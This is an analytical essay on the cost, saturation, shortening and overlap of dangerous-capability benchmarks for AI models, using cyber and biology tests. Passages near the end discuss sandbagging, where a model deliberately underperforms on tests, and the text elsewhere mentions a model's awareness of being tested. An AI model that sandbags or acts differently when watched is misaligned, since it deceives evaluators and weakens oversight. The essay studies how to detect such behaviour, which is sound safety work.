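Jackson and colleagues illustrate their approach with phishing, in which attackers trick people into revealing passwords or running harmful software. They examine how AI affects how realistic the messages are, who is targeted, how much of the attack is automated and how many attempts are made. They also examine countermeasures. A network can combine benchmark scores with red-teaming results and other evidence about such factors. Real incidents could also be useful. In one 2025 case, a criminal with limited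 technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month.

Most benchmarks do not supply the information such a network needs. Yu and colleagues found that 79% of the safety benchmarks they reviewed relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. Engineers who assess accident risk also estimate how uncertain each probability is and how much one failure makes another more likely. Yu and colleagues calculated that two systems with similar benchmark scores could differ tenfold in risk once released, depending on how common dangerous situations are in real use.

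A network can look more precise than it is. If the diagram leaves out a shared cause of error, such as leaked questions or a model's awareness of being tested, the network will double count the evidence just as a person might. The results also depend on numbers that are hard to obtain. In the exploit example, if 30% of safe models had the skill instead of 10%, the ceiling would fall from 50% to 25%, and the developer could not find out which figure was right by running more exploit benchmarks.

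## What do extra tests cost, and how far can a battery be cut?

An extra test can cost from a few dollars to several million, depending mainly on how much human work it needs. SecureBio estimates that developing a benchmark costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars, and that an uplift trial with enough participants for a clear result costs millions. Running a finished benchmark on a new model costs a fraction of what it cost to build. Evaluators can often cut that running cost sharply, because a few dozen questions can approximate the score from thousands. But a shortened test has the same weaknesses as the long one, and the largest savings are on tests that were already cheap.

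### Money, expert time and days before release

Using the developers' advertised prices, AISI estimates that one 100-million-token attempt at a cyber range costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. It made ten attempts per model on The Last Ones, its simulated company network. Bowley's *AI “Watershed Moment” or expensive pen tester?* cites a similar figure, about $80, for the best run by Opus 4.6, which took around ten hours. It also notes that Mythos Preview costs five times as much per token.

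| Item | Approximate cost | When the cost arises |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory uplift trial | Millions of dollars | Each trial |
| Building a benchmark | Tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars | Once per benchmark |
| Ten range attempts, Mythos Preview | $4,000 | Each model |
| Ten range attempts, Claude Opus 4.6 | $850 | Each model |
| Ten range attempts, GLM-5.2 | $460 | Each model |
| Ten range attempts, DeepSeek V4-Pro | $12 | Each model |

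Long tasks on general benchmarks cost similar amounts. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 attempts by nine models at nine benchmarks. That averages about $490 per model per benchmark, but a single run of GAIA, a test for AI assistants, can cost $2,829 with a leading model. The cost also depends on the software that connects a model to its tools, and one comparison found a 33-fold difference between set-ups on identical tasks.

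Evaluators could save money by giving models fewer tokens, but this can make a dangerous model look safe. AISI found that each doubling of the token limit raised success on its cyber tasks by about the same amount, so equal improvements become exponentially more expensive. With a limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. AISI has since tested models with large budgets in several other fields and concludes that tests with fixed budgets can systematically underestimate what models can do.

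Expert marking adds a cost that recurs with every model. If a model wrote 50 laboratory protocols and two specialists each spent an hour marking each one, at $150 an hour, the marking would cost $15,000. That is several times the cost of ten range attempts by Mythos Preview.

Time before release can be a tighter limit than money. A developer with enough computing capacity can run ten range attempts in parallel and finish within a day, whereas the novices in the trial by Hong and colleagues spent eight weeks in the laboratory. SecureBio thinks researchers might repeat such trials annually, but not for every model. Thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities may cost millions of dollars a year, according to *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, from the research organisation FAR.AI.

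A long battery might also displace deeper work. Pilditch (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, argues that cost forces evaluators to choose between covering many subjects and assessing a few in depth, and that slow evaluations leave less time to fix problems. Both claims are plausible, but Pilditch measures neither. Automated tests are unlikely to use up money needed for laboratory trials, since dropping Mythos Preview's range attempts would save only about $4,000. Staff time is a more serious concern, because a virologist marking answers to a sixth test cannot spend those hours on red teaming.

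Extra results could also make a system card harder to interpret. A developer could test this by withholding some of the results from half of its assessors.

### How many benchmarks are saturated?

The cost of building a benchmark matters more if the benchmark soon stops separating models. SecureBio says that benchmarks typically last a few model generations. If a benchmark costs $200,000 to build and usefully separates ten models before it saturates, it costs $20,000 per model to build, probably far more than it costs to run.

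Saturation is common among general benchmarks. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks and classed 29 of them as highly or very highly saturated, including 14 as very highly saturated. They compared the best score on each benchmark with the fifth best:

saturation index = e^(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

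The index is close to 1 when the gap is small compared with the expected error, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues call an index of at least 0.7 high and one of at least 0.9 very high. A high index doesn't mean that the models do well on the task, because five models that all do badly can also have nearly equal scores.

The count of 29 depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the error. To stop the largest benchmarks from dominating the results, they treat a benchmark of n questions as if it had only √n. Suppose the best and fifth-best models score 90% and 86% on 1,000 questions. Calculating the error as if there were about 32 questions gives an index of 0.79, or high saturation. With the full 1,000, the gap is 2.8 standard errors and the index is below 0.001.

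Repeating the analysis with the full number of questions left only 18% of the benchmarks in the same saturation category, out of five. Their ranking changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions. The study is therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are most saturated than about how many are saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues also looked for features that protect a benchmark from saturation. About 43% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the trend was not statistically significant. Keeping the questions private made no clear difference, although only four of the 60 benchmarks had private questions. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Larger benchmarks were also less saturated, but partly because the index depends on the standard error, which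 is smaller when there are more questions.

### Finding the uninformative questions

Even a benchmark that still separates models may contain many questions that nearly every model passes or fails. Evaluators can use item response theory to identify these questions from the answers of models that have already taken the test. Under the two-parameter formula used earlier for biology tasks, a question with discrimination a provides a²P(1 − P) of information about a model that has a probability P of passing it. This reaches its maximum of a²/4 when the model's ability equals the question's difficulty, which makes P one half, so doubling a question's discrimination quadruples the most information it can provide. Information adds up across questions, and the standard error of the estimated ability is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total.

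A developer that wants to know whether a model has crossed a capability threshold should therefore choose questions with difficulties near that threshold. Suppose the threshold is at an ability of 2 and every question has a discrimination of 2. The table shows how precisely 25 questions would measure a model exactly at the threshold.

| Difficulty of the questions | Chance of passing each one | Information per question | Standard error from 25 questions |
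|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 0.07 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 12% | 0.42 | 0.31 |

It would take about 350 questions of difficulty 0 to match the precision of 25 questions of difficulty 2. Precision matters most for models close to the threshold. If a model is far below the threshold, even a rough estimate will put it on the correct side.

The developer still has to decide where to set the threshold on the ability scale. The scale comes entirely from patterns of right and wrong answers, so it cannot show that an ability of 2 is enough to help someone produce a pathogen. Showing that would require an outside criterion, such as the results of an uplift trial.

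### Adaptive testing, step by step

A fixed set of questions cannot be ideal for every model, because the most informative difficulty depends on ability. Adaptive testing, which examiners have long used with people, chooses the questions as the test proceeds:

1. Evaluators collect the answers of many existing models to every question, and use them to estimate each question's difficulty and discrimination. This step is called calibration.
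2. They give the new model a starting ability, usually the average of 0.
3. The software selects the unused question that provides the most information at the current estimate.
4. The model answers, and the software re-estimates its ability from all its answers so far.
5. The software repeats steps 3 and 4 until it reaches a fixed number of questions or the standard error is small enough.

For example, suppose every question has a discrimination of 2 and abilities in the calibration group have a standard deviation of 1. The new model's estimated ability starts at 0, and its first question has a difficulty of 0. If it passes, the estimate rises to 0.52, so the next question has about that difficulty. Passing that one would raise the estimate to 0.91, and failing it would lower it to 0.17. The changes become smaller as answers accumulate. A developer who only wants to know whether the model's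 ability exceeds a threshold could change step 3 to select the question that is most informative at that threshold.

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on six language models at many points during their training. The questions were calibrated with 102 other models. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, adaptive testing gave steadier results than random selection with one-fiftieth as many questions, and its results better predicted performance on a related benchmark. Reaching a chosen precision took about 20 questions early in one model's training and more than 80 midway.

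Adaptive testing also selected fewer faulty questions. A random selection of 100 MMLU questions contained an average of 0.75 with known labelling errors, compared with 0.01 for an adaptive selection. Strong models fail a question with a wrong answer key as often as weak ones do, so the question discriminates poorly between them and the software rarely selects it.

The method is weakest for models stronger than any in the calibration group. Calibration cannot measure the difficulty of questions that no earlier model solved, so they all look equally hard. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend recalibrating regularly. The weakness is serious for dangerous-capability tests, because developers most need them for models that surpass all earlier ones, and the unsolved questions may be the most relevant.

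### A shorter test of hazardous knowledge

Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tried adaptive testing on six safety benchmarks, including the biology questions in WMDP. They had 29 models' answers to all 1,273 of those questions. In each trial they calibrated on 19 models and tested how well a short version ranked the other ten.

An adaptive test of 78 questions ranked the ten models much as the full set did, with an average rank correlation of 0.90. But 78 questions chosen at random achieved 0.86, so most of the saving came from asking fewer questions rather than from choosing them adaptively. With 234 questions, the correlations were 0.92 for the adaptive test and 0.91 for random selection.

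A short test with a rank correlation of 0.90 can also misorder models that rank close together. If it swapped the first of ten models with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, the rank correlation would still be 0.94. A developer comparing a new model with its predecessor could therefore get the order wrong even with a short test that ranks models well overall.

Results varied on the other benchmarks. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 prompts about many kinds of risk, six adaptive questions reached 0.91 and six random ones reached 0.73. On SafetyBench, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 questions, while adaptive selection had not reached 0.90 after 3,000. Spagliardi and colleagues recommend these methods for benchmarks that evaluators will use on many models, because calibration may use more resources than it saves in a single evaluation.

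Shortening a multiple-choice test such as WMDP would save little money. If each question cost five cents, running all the biology questions would cost about $64 per model and the short version about $4. Ten attempts at a cyber range cost far more, but a range is in effect a single question with many steps, so evaluators cannot shorten it by selecting questions.

### From 5,000 questions to 75

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues shortened a whole set of benchmarks at once. They gave eight benchmarks with 5,255 questions to as many as 192 models and estimated each model's ability on each benchmark. The benchmarks cover refusal of harmful requests, unnecessary refusal of harmless ones, and truthfulness. None measures a model's ability to help cause harm, so the study is evidence about the shortening method but not about how far a dangerous-capability battery can be cut.

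Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variance in these abilities across 134 models with complete data. Two benchmarks of harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, correlated at 0.89, so they provided nearly the same information about refusal. Both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard, where models score higher for answering harmless requests that look dangerous. An average of all eight scores would therefore count refusal several times, in opposite directions that partly cancel out.

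They then selected 25 questions for each factor, 75 in total, and tested them on models that had played no part in the selection.

| Factor | Error with 25 selected questions | Error with 25 random questions | Rank correlation, selected | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

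In a summary of the study, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe these errors as about 5% of a standard deviation, which seems far too small. Errors of that size would barely change the order of the models, giving rank correlations above 0.99, whereas a rank correlation of 0.83 suggests errors of more than half a standard deviation. The figures are more likely fractions of the full score, which would make the typical error four to seven percentage points. Estimates with that much error are accurate enough to detect a large change between versions of a model, but not to rank models with similar scores.

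Adaptive selection helped most when the test was very short. On three of the benchmarks, ten adaptively chosen questions gave estimates with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. With 50 questions, random selection did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. An evaluator who can run 50 questions per benchmark may therefore gain little from calibration.

Selection can also pick questions that seem informative only by chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues checked this by splitting their AI models into two halves and fitting the statistical model separately to each. The 25 AdvBench questions with the highest discrimination in one half kept only 28% of it in the other. Restraining extreme estimates raised this to 68%, but anyone calibrating on 20 or 30 models should still expect some of the top-ranked questions to discriminate less well on other models.

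### Predicting many benchmarks from a few questions

Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, predicted a model's scores on tasks it had not been tested on. Their dataset, WILD, has the answers of 65 models to 109,564 questions from 163 tasks, including mathematics, coding and finance. Their method used a new model's answers to 16 adaptively chosen questions from other tasks to predict its scores on 112 tasks, with an average error of less than seven percentage points.

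This shows that general benchmarks overlap heavily. However, with 128 questions the average error only fell to just under six points, so some differences between models are hard to predict from general ability. That error is larger than many differences between leading models. For example, Anthropic's recent models differed by at most four points on VCT.

Krumdick and colleagues also considered the price of each question. With GPT-4o, a question from a task about faulty tables cost 60 times as much as one about world religions. Selecting questions by information per expected token reduced the tokens needed to reach a seven-point error from 141,000 to 22,000. Selecting them by low cost alone did not work well.

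The main analysis excluded models that reason at length before answering, though a preliminary check suggested the method would work for them too. The 65 models ranged from very small to large commercial ones, so the predictions would probably explain less of the variation among frontier models alone.

### When to stop repeating a test

Evaluators often run each question several times, because a model may pass on one attempt and fail on the next. Pilditch's tool, optstop, reduces the number of repetitions. It does not need calibrated questions, so it is more suitable for a new dangerous-capability test than methods that do. AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains that the tool stops testing when the estimate is precise enough or when its range of uncertainty has stopped shrinking. It applies these rules both to repetitions of one question and to the whole set of questions for a model.

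Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings with three kinds of scoring, using public benchmarks and older models such as GPT-4o. Each setting had about 200 questions, each repeated ten times, for about 2,000 attempts. The tool would have stopped testing once the score was known to within 2.5 percentage points with 97% confidence. This would have avoided between 57% and 97% of the attempts and changed the score by 0.6 points on average, and never by more than 2.2.

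These savings depend on having planned ten repetitions. An evaluator who planned only one or two would save much less. In the most favourable setting, the tool stopped after 54 attempts, so it never tried at least 146 of the 200 questions. That is acceptable for estimating an average, but not if one of the untried questions would have revealed a dangerous ability.

A rare success can be the most important result of a safety test. A model that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row. Pilditch's tool therefore multiplies its uncertainty estimate by five when estimated success is below 1%, so that testing continues for longer. None of the nine settings had a success rate that low, so Pilditch checked this safeguard separately.

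The precision rule would not help with a cyber range that a model completes about half the time, because a precision of 2.5 points would require almost 1,900 attempts. AISI made ten. The evaluator could accept much less precision, or use the money saved on cheaper tests to raise the token limit on the range.

### What a short test inherits

All these methods evaluate a short test by how well it reproduces results on other test questions, not by how well it predicts harm. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say of their own short tests that reproducing a benchmark with fewer questions "does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment".

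Suppose a full battery has a validity coefficient of 0.50 and a short version correlates at 0.95 with the full score. If the difference between the two is only noise, the short version's validity coefficient is 0.50 × 0.95, or 0.475. Removing 98% of the questions would then lower the coefficient by only 0.025. But if the full battery doesn't test manual skill, the short version won't either, and if the full battery doesn't predict harm at all, neither will the short one.

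Shortening a battery can remove its most useful part. In the invented example of eight models, the photograph test was uncorrelated with the average of the five existing tests. If an analyst fitted a single ability to the whole battery, the photograph questions would show almost no discrimination, and the software would drop them first. Without them, the battery would explain 80% of the variance in novices' success instead of 100%.

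Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a similar loss. When they built a short test for the truthfulness factor alone, its ranking of models on TruthfulQA, one of the benchmarks behind that factor, had a correlation of 0.73 with the full ranking. The correlation fell to 0.60 when they spread the same number of questions over a single test for all eight benchmarks. Evaluators can limit this loss by shortening each kind of test separately. They should also have a specialist read the questions that the software rejects, because a question with low discrimination may be faulty or may measure something the rest of the battery misses.

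Long tests can also reveal sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms. A model that fails easy questions but passes hard ones has a suspicious pattern even if its total score looks normal. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to change their behaviour on only some of 196 HarmBench questions, checking for such patterns caught at least 90% of cases, with a 10% false-alarm rate. It caught only 35% when the models changed their behaviour on every question, but comparing a model's estimated ability on 40 questions with its earlier record caught 84% of those cases. A ten-question test would be cheaper but leave much less of a pattern to check.

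## When is it worth keeping overlapping tests?

A test that hardly improves the average forecast can still be worth keeping. It may average out noise in other scores, reveal a fault in one of them, or cover a kind of harm that they miss. Incremental validity is calculated across past models, most of which were not specially trained for hacking or biology, but a safety team also has to prepare for the exceptions. These are good reasons for some overlap, although a test that protects against one of these problems is often useless against another.

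### Averaging out noise

In 1910, Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published a formula for how reliability grows as a test gets longer. Suppose that several tests are parallel, meaning that they measure the same ability equally well and have independent errors. If each has a reliability of r, the average of k such tests has a reliability of:

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

Averaging k tests leaves the variance from ability unchanged and divides the error variance by k. If each test has a reliability of 0.60, error makes up 0.40 of its score variance. Averaging three tests cuts this to 0.13, so ability accounts for 0.60 out of 0.73, or 82%, of the variance in the average score.

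| Parallel tests | Reliability if one test has 0.60 | Reliability if one test has 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

The gain from each added test shrinks quickly. If the ability correlates at 0.50 with the criterion, adding a second of the noisier tests raises R-squared from 0.150 to 0.188, and adding a third raises it to 0.205. Seven more raise it only to 0.234.

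In this formula, k can also count questions or attempts, and adding those is usually cheaper than building a new benchmark. If a single attempt at a cyber range had a reliability of 0.20, ten attempts would have a reliability of 0.71 and twenty would have 0.83. The extra ten would cost about $4,000 for Mythos Preview. This supports running more attempts at noisy tests such as cyber ranges, but it gives almost no reason to add another long question set, because the biology questions in WMDP probably already have a reliability of about 0.98.

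Repetition removes only independent errors. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard and tried six ways of relating the questions to underlying abilities. All six left a significant amount of non-random error. Some questions also correlated with each other more than the abilities could explain, so a hundred questions may carry less information than the formula implies.

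### Checking one method against another

Tests that share a format can share an error. A model that is good at guessing the right option in multiple-choice questions will score too high on every multiple-choice test, and the tests' agreement will look like confirmation. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod table to detect this problem. The analyst measures at least two abilities, each by at least two methods, and compares all the correlations.

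The example below uses invented figures for biology and cyber skill. Each skill is measured by written questions and by agent tasks, in which the model carries out a piece of work. Reliabilities are in brackets.

| | Biology questions | Cyber questions | Biology agent tasks | Cyber agent tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | (0.85) | | | |
| Cyber questions | 0.70 | (0.85) | | |
| Biology agent tasks | 0.50 | 0.35 | (0.80) | |
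| Cyber agent tasks | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.65 | (0.80) |

Campbell and Fiske said that two measures of the same ability should correlate even when their methods differ, and should correlate more strongly than measures of different abilities do. These tests fail the second requirement, because the two biology tests correlate at 0.50, while the biology and cyber questions, which share only their format, correlate at 0.70. If the two methods have nothing in common, about 50% of the variance in the biology questions reflects biology skill, 35% comes from the question format, and 15% is random error.

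Averaging a biology question set with a set of agent tasks would measure biology skill better than averaging it with a second question set, even though the two question sets would agree much more closely. The question sets would correlate at 0.85, which gives their average a reliability of 0.92 by the Spearman–Brown formula, but only 54% of that average's variance would reflect biology skill. Adding more question sets could not raise this share above 59%. With one question set and one set of agent tasks, it would be 67%.

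Real benchmarks have format effects too. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analyzed the results with an adapted version of Campbell and Fiske's approach. For benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, they used regression to predict each pair's correlation. The coefficient was 0.275 for sharing a format and 0.138 for sharing a concept. For example, a multiple-choice test of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice tests rather than with refusal tests whose written answers a language model marks.

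Existing benchmarks do not cover every combination of concept and format, so the regression may not fully separate their effects. Desai and colleagues also excluded tests that take more than one exchange with the model, including agent tasks. Their study is good evidence that format matters, but it does not measure the difference between questions and agent tasks that my invented table illustrates.

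A second question format can expose a flaw in the multiple-choice benchmark WMDP. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on its biology questions, compared with 25% for random guessing. They made one version without the questions that models could answer from the options alone, and another in which the model never sees the options together. They then compared filtering hazardous knowledge out of the training data with suppressing it after training. Suppression did slightly better on the multiple-choice version and filtering did slightly better on the other, so a developer who used only one format could have been too confident about which method worked better.

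Checking for faults is a reason to add a test that measures the same ability by a different method, such as agent tasks alongside questions, but not a third multiple-choice set. When the methods give different results, the developer still has to find out why, since agent tasks may also require skills that the questions don't test.

### Models that break the old pattern

A correlation between general and hazardous capabilities partly reflects how developers have trained their models so far, and training them differently can change it. Correlations can even change sign between groups of models, as Sha and Zhao found for mathematics and story reasoning.

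Security companies and researchers already train models that are better at cyber tasks than most models of similar general ability. In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) gave two of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 models further training on cyber security, then compared them with the originals on 13 cyber measures and on general tests such as MMLU.

| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average on cyber tests |
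|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 73.4 | 48.6 |
| MiST-8B | 74.9 | 61.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.6 | 54.6 |
| MiST-32B | 82.1 | 63.2 |

MiST-8B scored well below Qwen3-32B on MMLU but seven points higher on the cyber tests, so ranking the two by MMLU alone would have reversed their order on cyber. The two original models differed by 8.2 points on MMLU and 6.0 on the cyber tests. At that rate, MiST-8B's 1.5-point MMLU gain over the lower-scoring original would predict a cyber gain of about one point, but the actual gain was 13.1.

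Most of these tests measure knowledge and written analysis, so the gains do not show that the models became better at attacking a network. The gains were also uneven. The smaller model's score on one threat-intelligence task rose from 9% to 57%, which accounts for more than a quarter of its average gain. The larger model did not improve on the computer-security part of MMLU, so a developer who had kept only that test would have missed the change.

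Leaked questions might explain some of the improvement. Ovadia and colleagues removed known benchmark records from their source material and dropped any training text that shared 13 consecutive words with a test. This removed about 3.8% of the candidate texts, but paraphrased questions may have remained.

Similar gains have occurred on tasks closer to real attacks. *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026) describes two models: Cyber-Zero, which gained 13.1 points on capture-the-flag tests after training on simulated attempts at such exercises, and Foundation-Sec-8B, which did as well on cyber tasks as a general model with almost nine times as many parameters. According to the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026), a later reasoning version of Foundation-Sec-8B scored 68.3% on MMLU, slightly below the 69.8% of an ordinary model of the same size.

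Further training does not always break the pattern. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues trained versions of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss to be as capable as possible in biology or cyber security. Many biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model stopped refusing, while its general reasoning stayed largely the same. The cyber scores barely changed, and any improvement was within the margin of error. Most remaining failures on cyber tasks were general ones, such as poor time management. OpenAI concluded in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that neither version reached its "High" level of capability.

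Developers can also give a model less hazardous knowledge than its general ability would predict. By filtering their training data, O'Brien and colleagues produced models with much less hazardous biology knowledge and no observed loss of unrelated abilities. Wallace and colleagues report that a milder measure at OpenAI had no such effect, since gpt-oss had about half as much biology-related data in its initial training as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability, but did about as well on biology tests. For a model with filtered data, a general index could therefore greatly overestimate hazardous knowledge or be about right, and the developer would need a biology test to find out which.

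Some specialised models have no general score to start from. Evo 2, for example, works with DNA sequences instead of ordinary language. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that further training improved Evo 2 on one risk-relevant measure, but its overall performance remained modest.

A general index is a poor safeguard against such surprises if it does not cover the subject in question. According to *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch AI's general index contains almost no cyber benchmarks, and Epoch AI had to add 34 to build its cyber index. Forecasts based on earlier models can also go out of date within months. For example, AISI's estimate of the doubling time for cyber tasks fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends.

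A developer can use even a redundant test to check whether a new model still follows the pattern seen in earlier models. Suppose a general index usually predicts cyber scores to within about 5 points, and a cyber test of 400 questions adds at most 2.5 points of random error, for a combined error of about 5.6 points. A model that follows the pattern would score at least 13 points above its prediction only about 1% of the time, so a gain as large as MiST-8B's would be a clear warning. The larger model's gain of 8.6 points would be easier to dismiss, since chance would produce a gain at least that large about 6% of the time.

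There is reason to keep at least one good test in every hazardous subject. Two different kinds of test are preferable, because one of the cyber tests did not detect the larger MiST model's improvement at all. For an open-weight model, there is also reason to repeat the tests after further training, because outsiders can train it too. There is much less reason to keep several general benchmarks that all predict the same cyber score.

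### Rare routes to harm

A battery has good content coverage if it includes a test for each serious way the harm could happen, whether or not that test improves the average forecast. The Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies, is similar. It combines five signs, including heart rate and breathing, and Desai and colleagues cite it as a measure whose parts need not correlate. A midwife would still check a baby's heart rate even if breathing predicted it in nearly every case.

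Content coverage and incremental validity can lead to opposite decisions about whether to keep a test. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models could cause serious harm by a common route, and an existing test identifies all of them perfectly. One other model could cause serious harm only by a rare route, which the test misses. The existing test already explains 98.9% of the variance in which models are dangerous, so a perfect test of the rare route could add only 0.011 to R-squared.

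The developer probably could not measure even that small gain. If a study included 80 of these models chosen at random, it would have a 92% chance of missing the one exception, and the new test would then appear to add nothing. But if an attack by the rare route would do a hundred times as much damage, that single model would account for half the total potential harm.

Cyber security has several such routes. Epoch AI's cyber index includes a benchmark of 405 smart contracts (programs that hold and transfer cryptocurrency) that attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025. Stealing money from a smart contract does not require breaking into a company's network, so even an excellent cyber range could leave this route untested. But Mythos Preview exploited every vulnerability Anthropic gave it in this kind of test. A developer with a model at that level should assume the model can use this route.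 Running the same test again would nominally cover the route but provide no new information.

A test's name is also weak evidence of what it covers. BBQ is a set of questions meant to detect social bias, and its accuracy score is often the only bias result companies report for new models. Desai and colleagues found that this score correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. A battery containing BBQ would therefore appear to cover bias while mostly measuring reasoning again. A biology battery could have the same problem if its test of a rare route mainly required general scientific knowledge.

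Content coverage justifies adding the first test of a serious route that the battery leaves out, even if the test is fairly crude, but not a fourth test of a route already covered. Coverage needs a limit because critics can always imagine another route and, under an "any" rule, each added test brings more false alarms. Specialists should therefore list the plausible routes and explain why each matters before they see any scores.

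### Leaks and deliberate underperformance

If test questions leak, as in the earlier virology example, a model can answer them from memory. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers hid one answer option in benchmark questions, including some from MMLU, and models guessed the missing option more than half the time. The paper treats memorisation as another effect of the measuring method, like the format effects in Campbell and Fiske's table.

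A second test only helps if it is unlikely to have leaked into training data along with the first. Shared leakage is a particular problem in cyber security, where many benchmarks and training sets draw on the same public records of software flaws. In biology, an older test called ProtocolQA uses published procedures. OpenAI took more care with TroubleshootingBench, which Wallace and colleagues introduced. Specialists wrote down procedures they had used in their own laboratories and that were not available online, then added errors for the model to diagnose.

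The version of gpt-oss with further biology training was only slightly better than DeepSeek's R1 on ProtocolQA, but even the original version was significantly better than the competing open-weight models on TroubleshootingBench. Leaked material might have helped the competitors on ProtocolQA, the older test. TroubleshootingBench also puts more weight on practical laboratory knowledge, which could explain the difference without any leak.

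A score can also be too low. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on a written test about biological threats because it refused to answer, although it did well on other biology tests. OpenAI knew that safety training had caused the refusals. Deliberate underperformance would be harder to recognise, but inconsistent answers across tests of the same ability can reveal it, and can also reveal leaked questions.

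When two overlapping tests disagree, the comparison does not show which score is wrong. If a model scores 80 on a public biology test and 40 on a private one of similar difficulty, it may have memorised the public questions or underperformed on the private ones. Averaging the scores to 60 would hide the disagreement. A third test, with new questions and a different format, would help determine which explanation is right. Until then, the developer should make its safety decision as if the higher score were correct.

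These risks justify a private test that overlaps heavily with a public one, but not another public test built from the same source material. The private test is worth having even if the two scores normally agree so well that it adds nothing to the forecast. Overlapping tests would not reveal a model that underperformed to the same extent on every test in the subject. The developer could then only look for scores far below what the model's general ability would predict.
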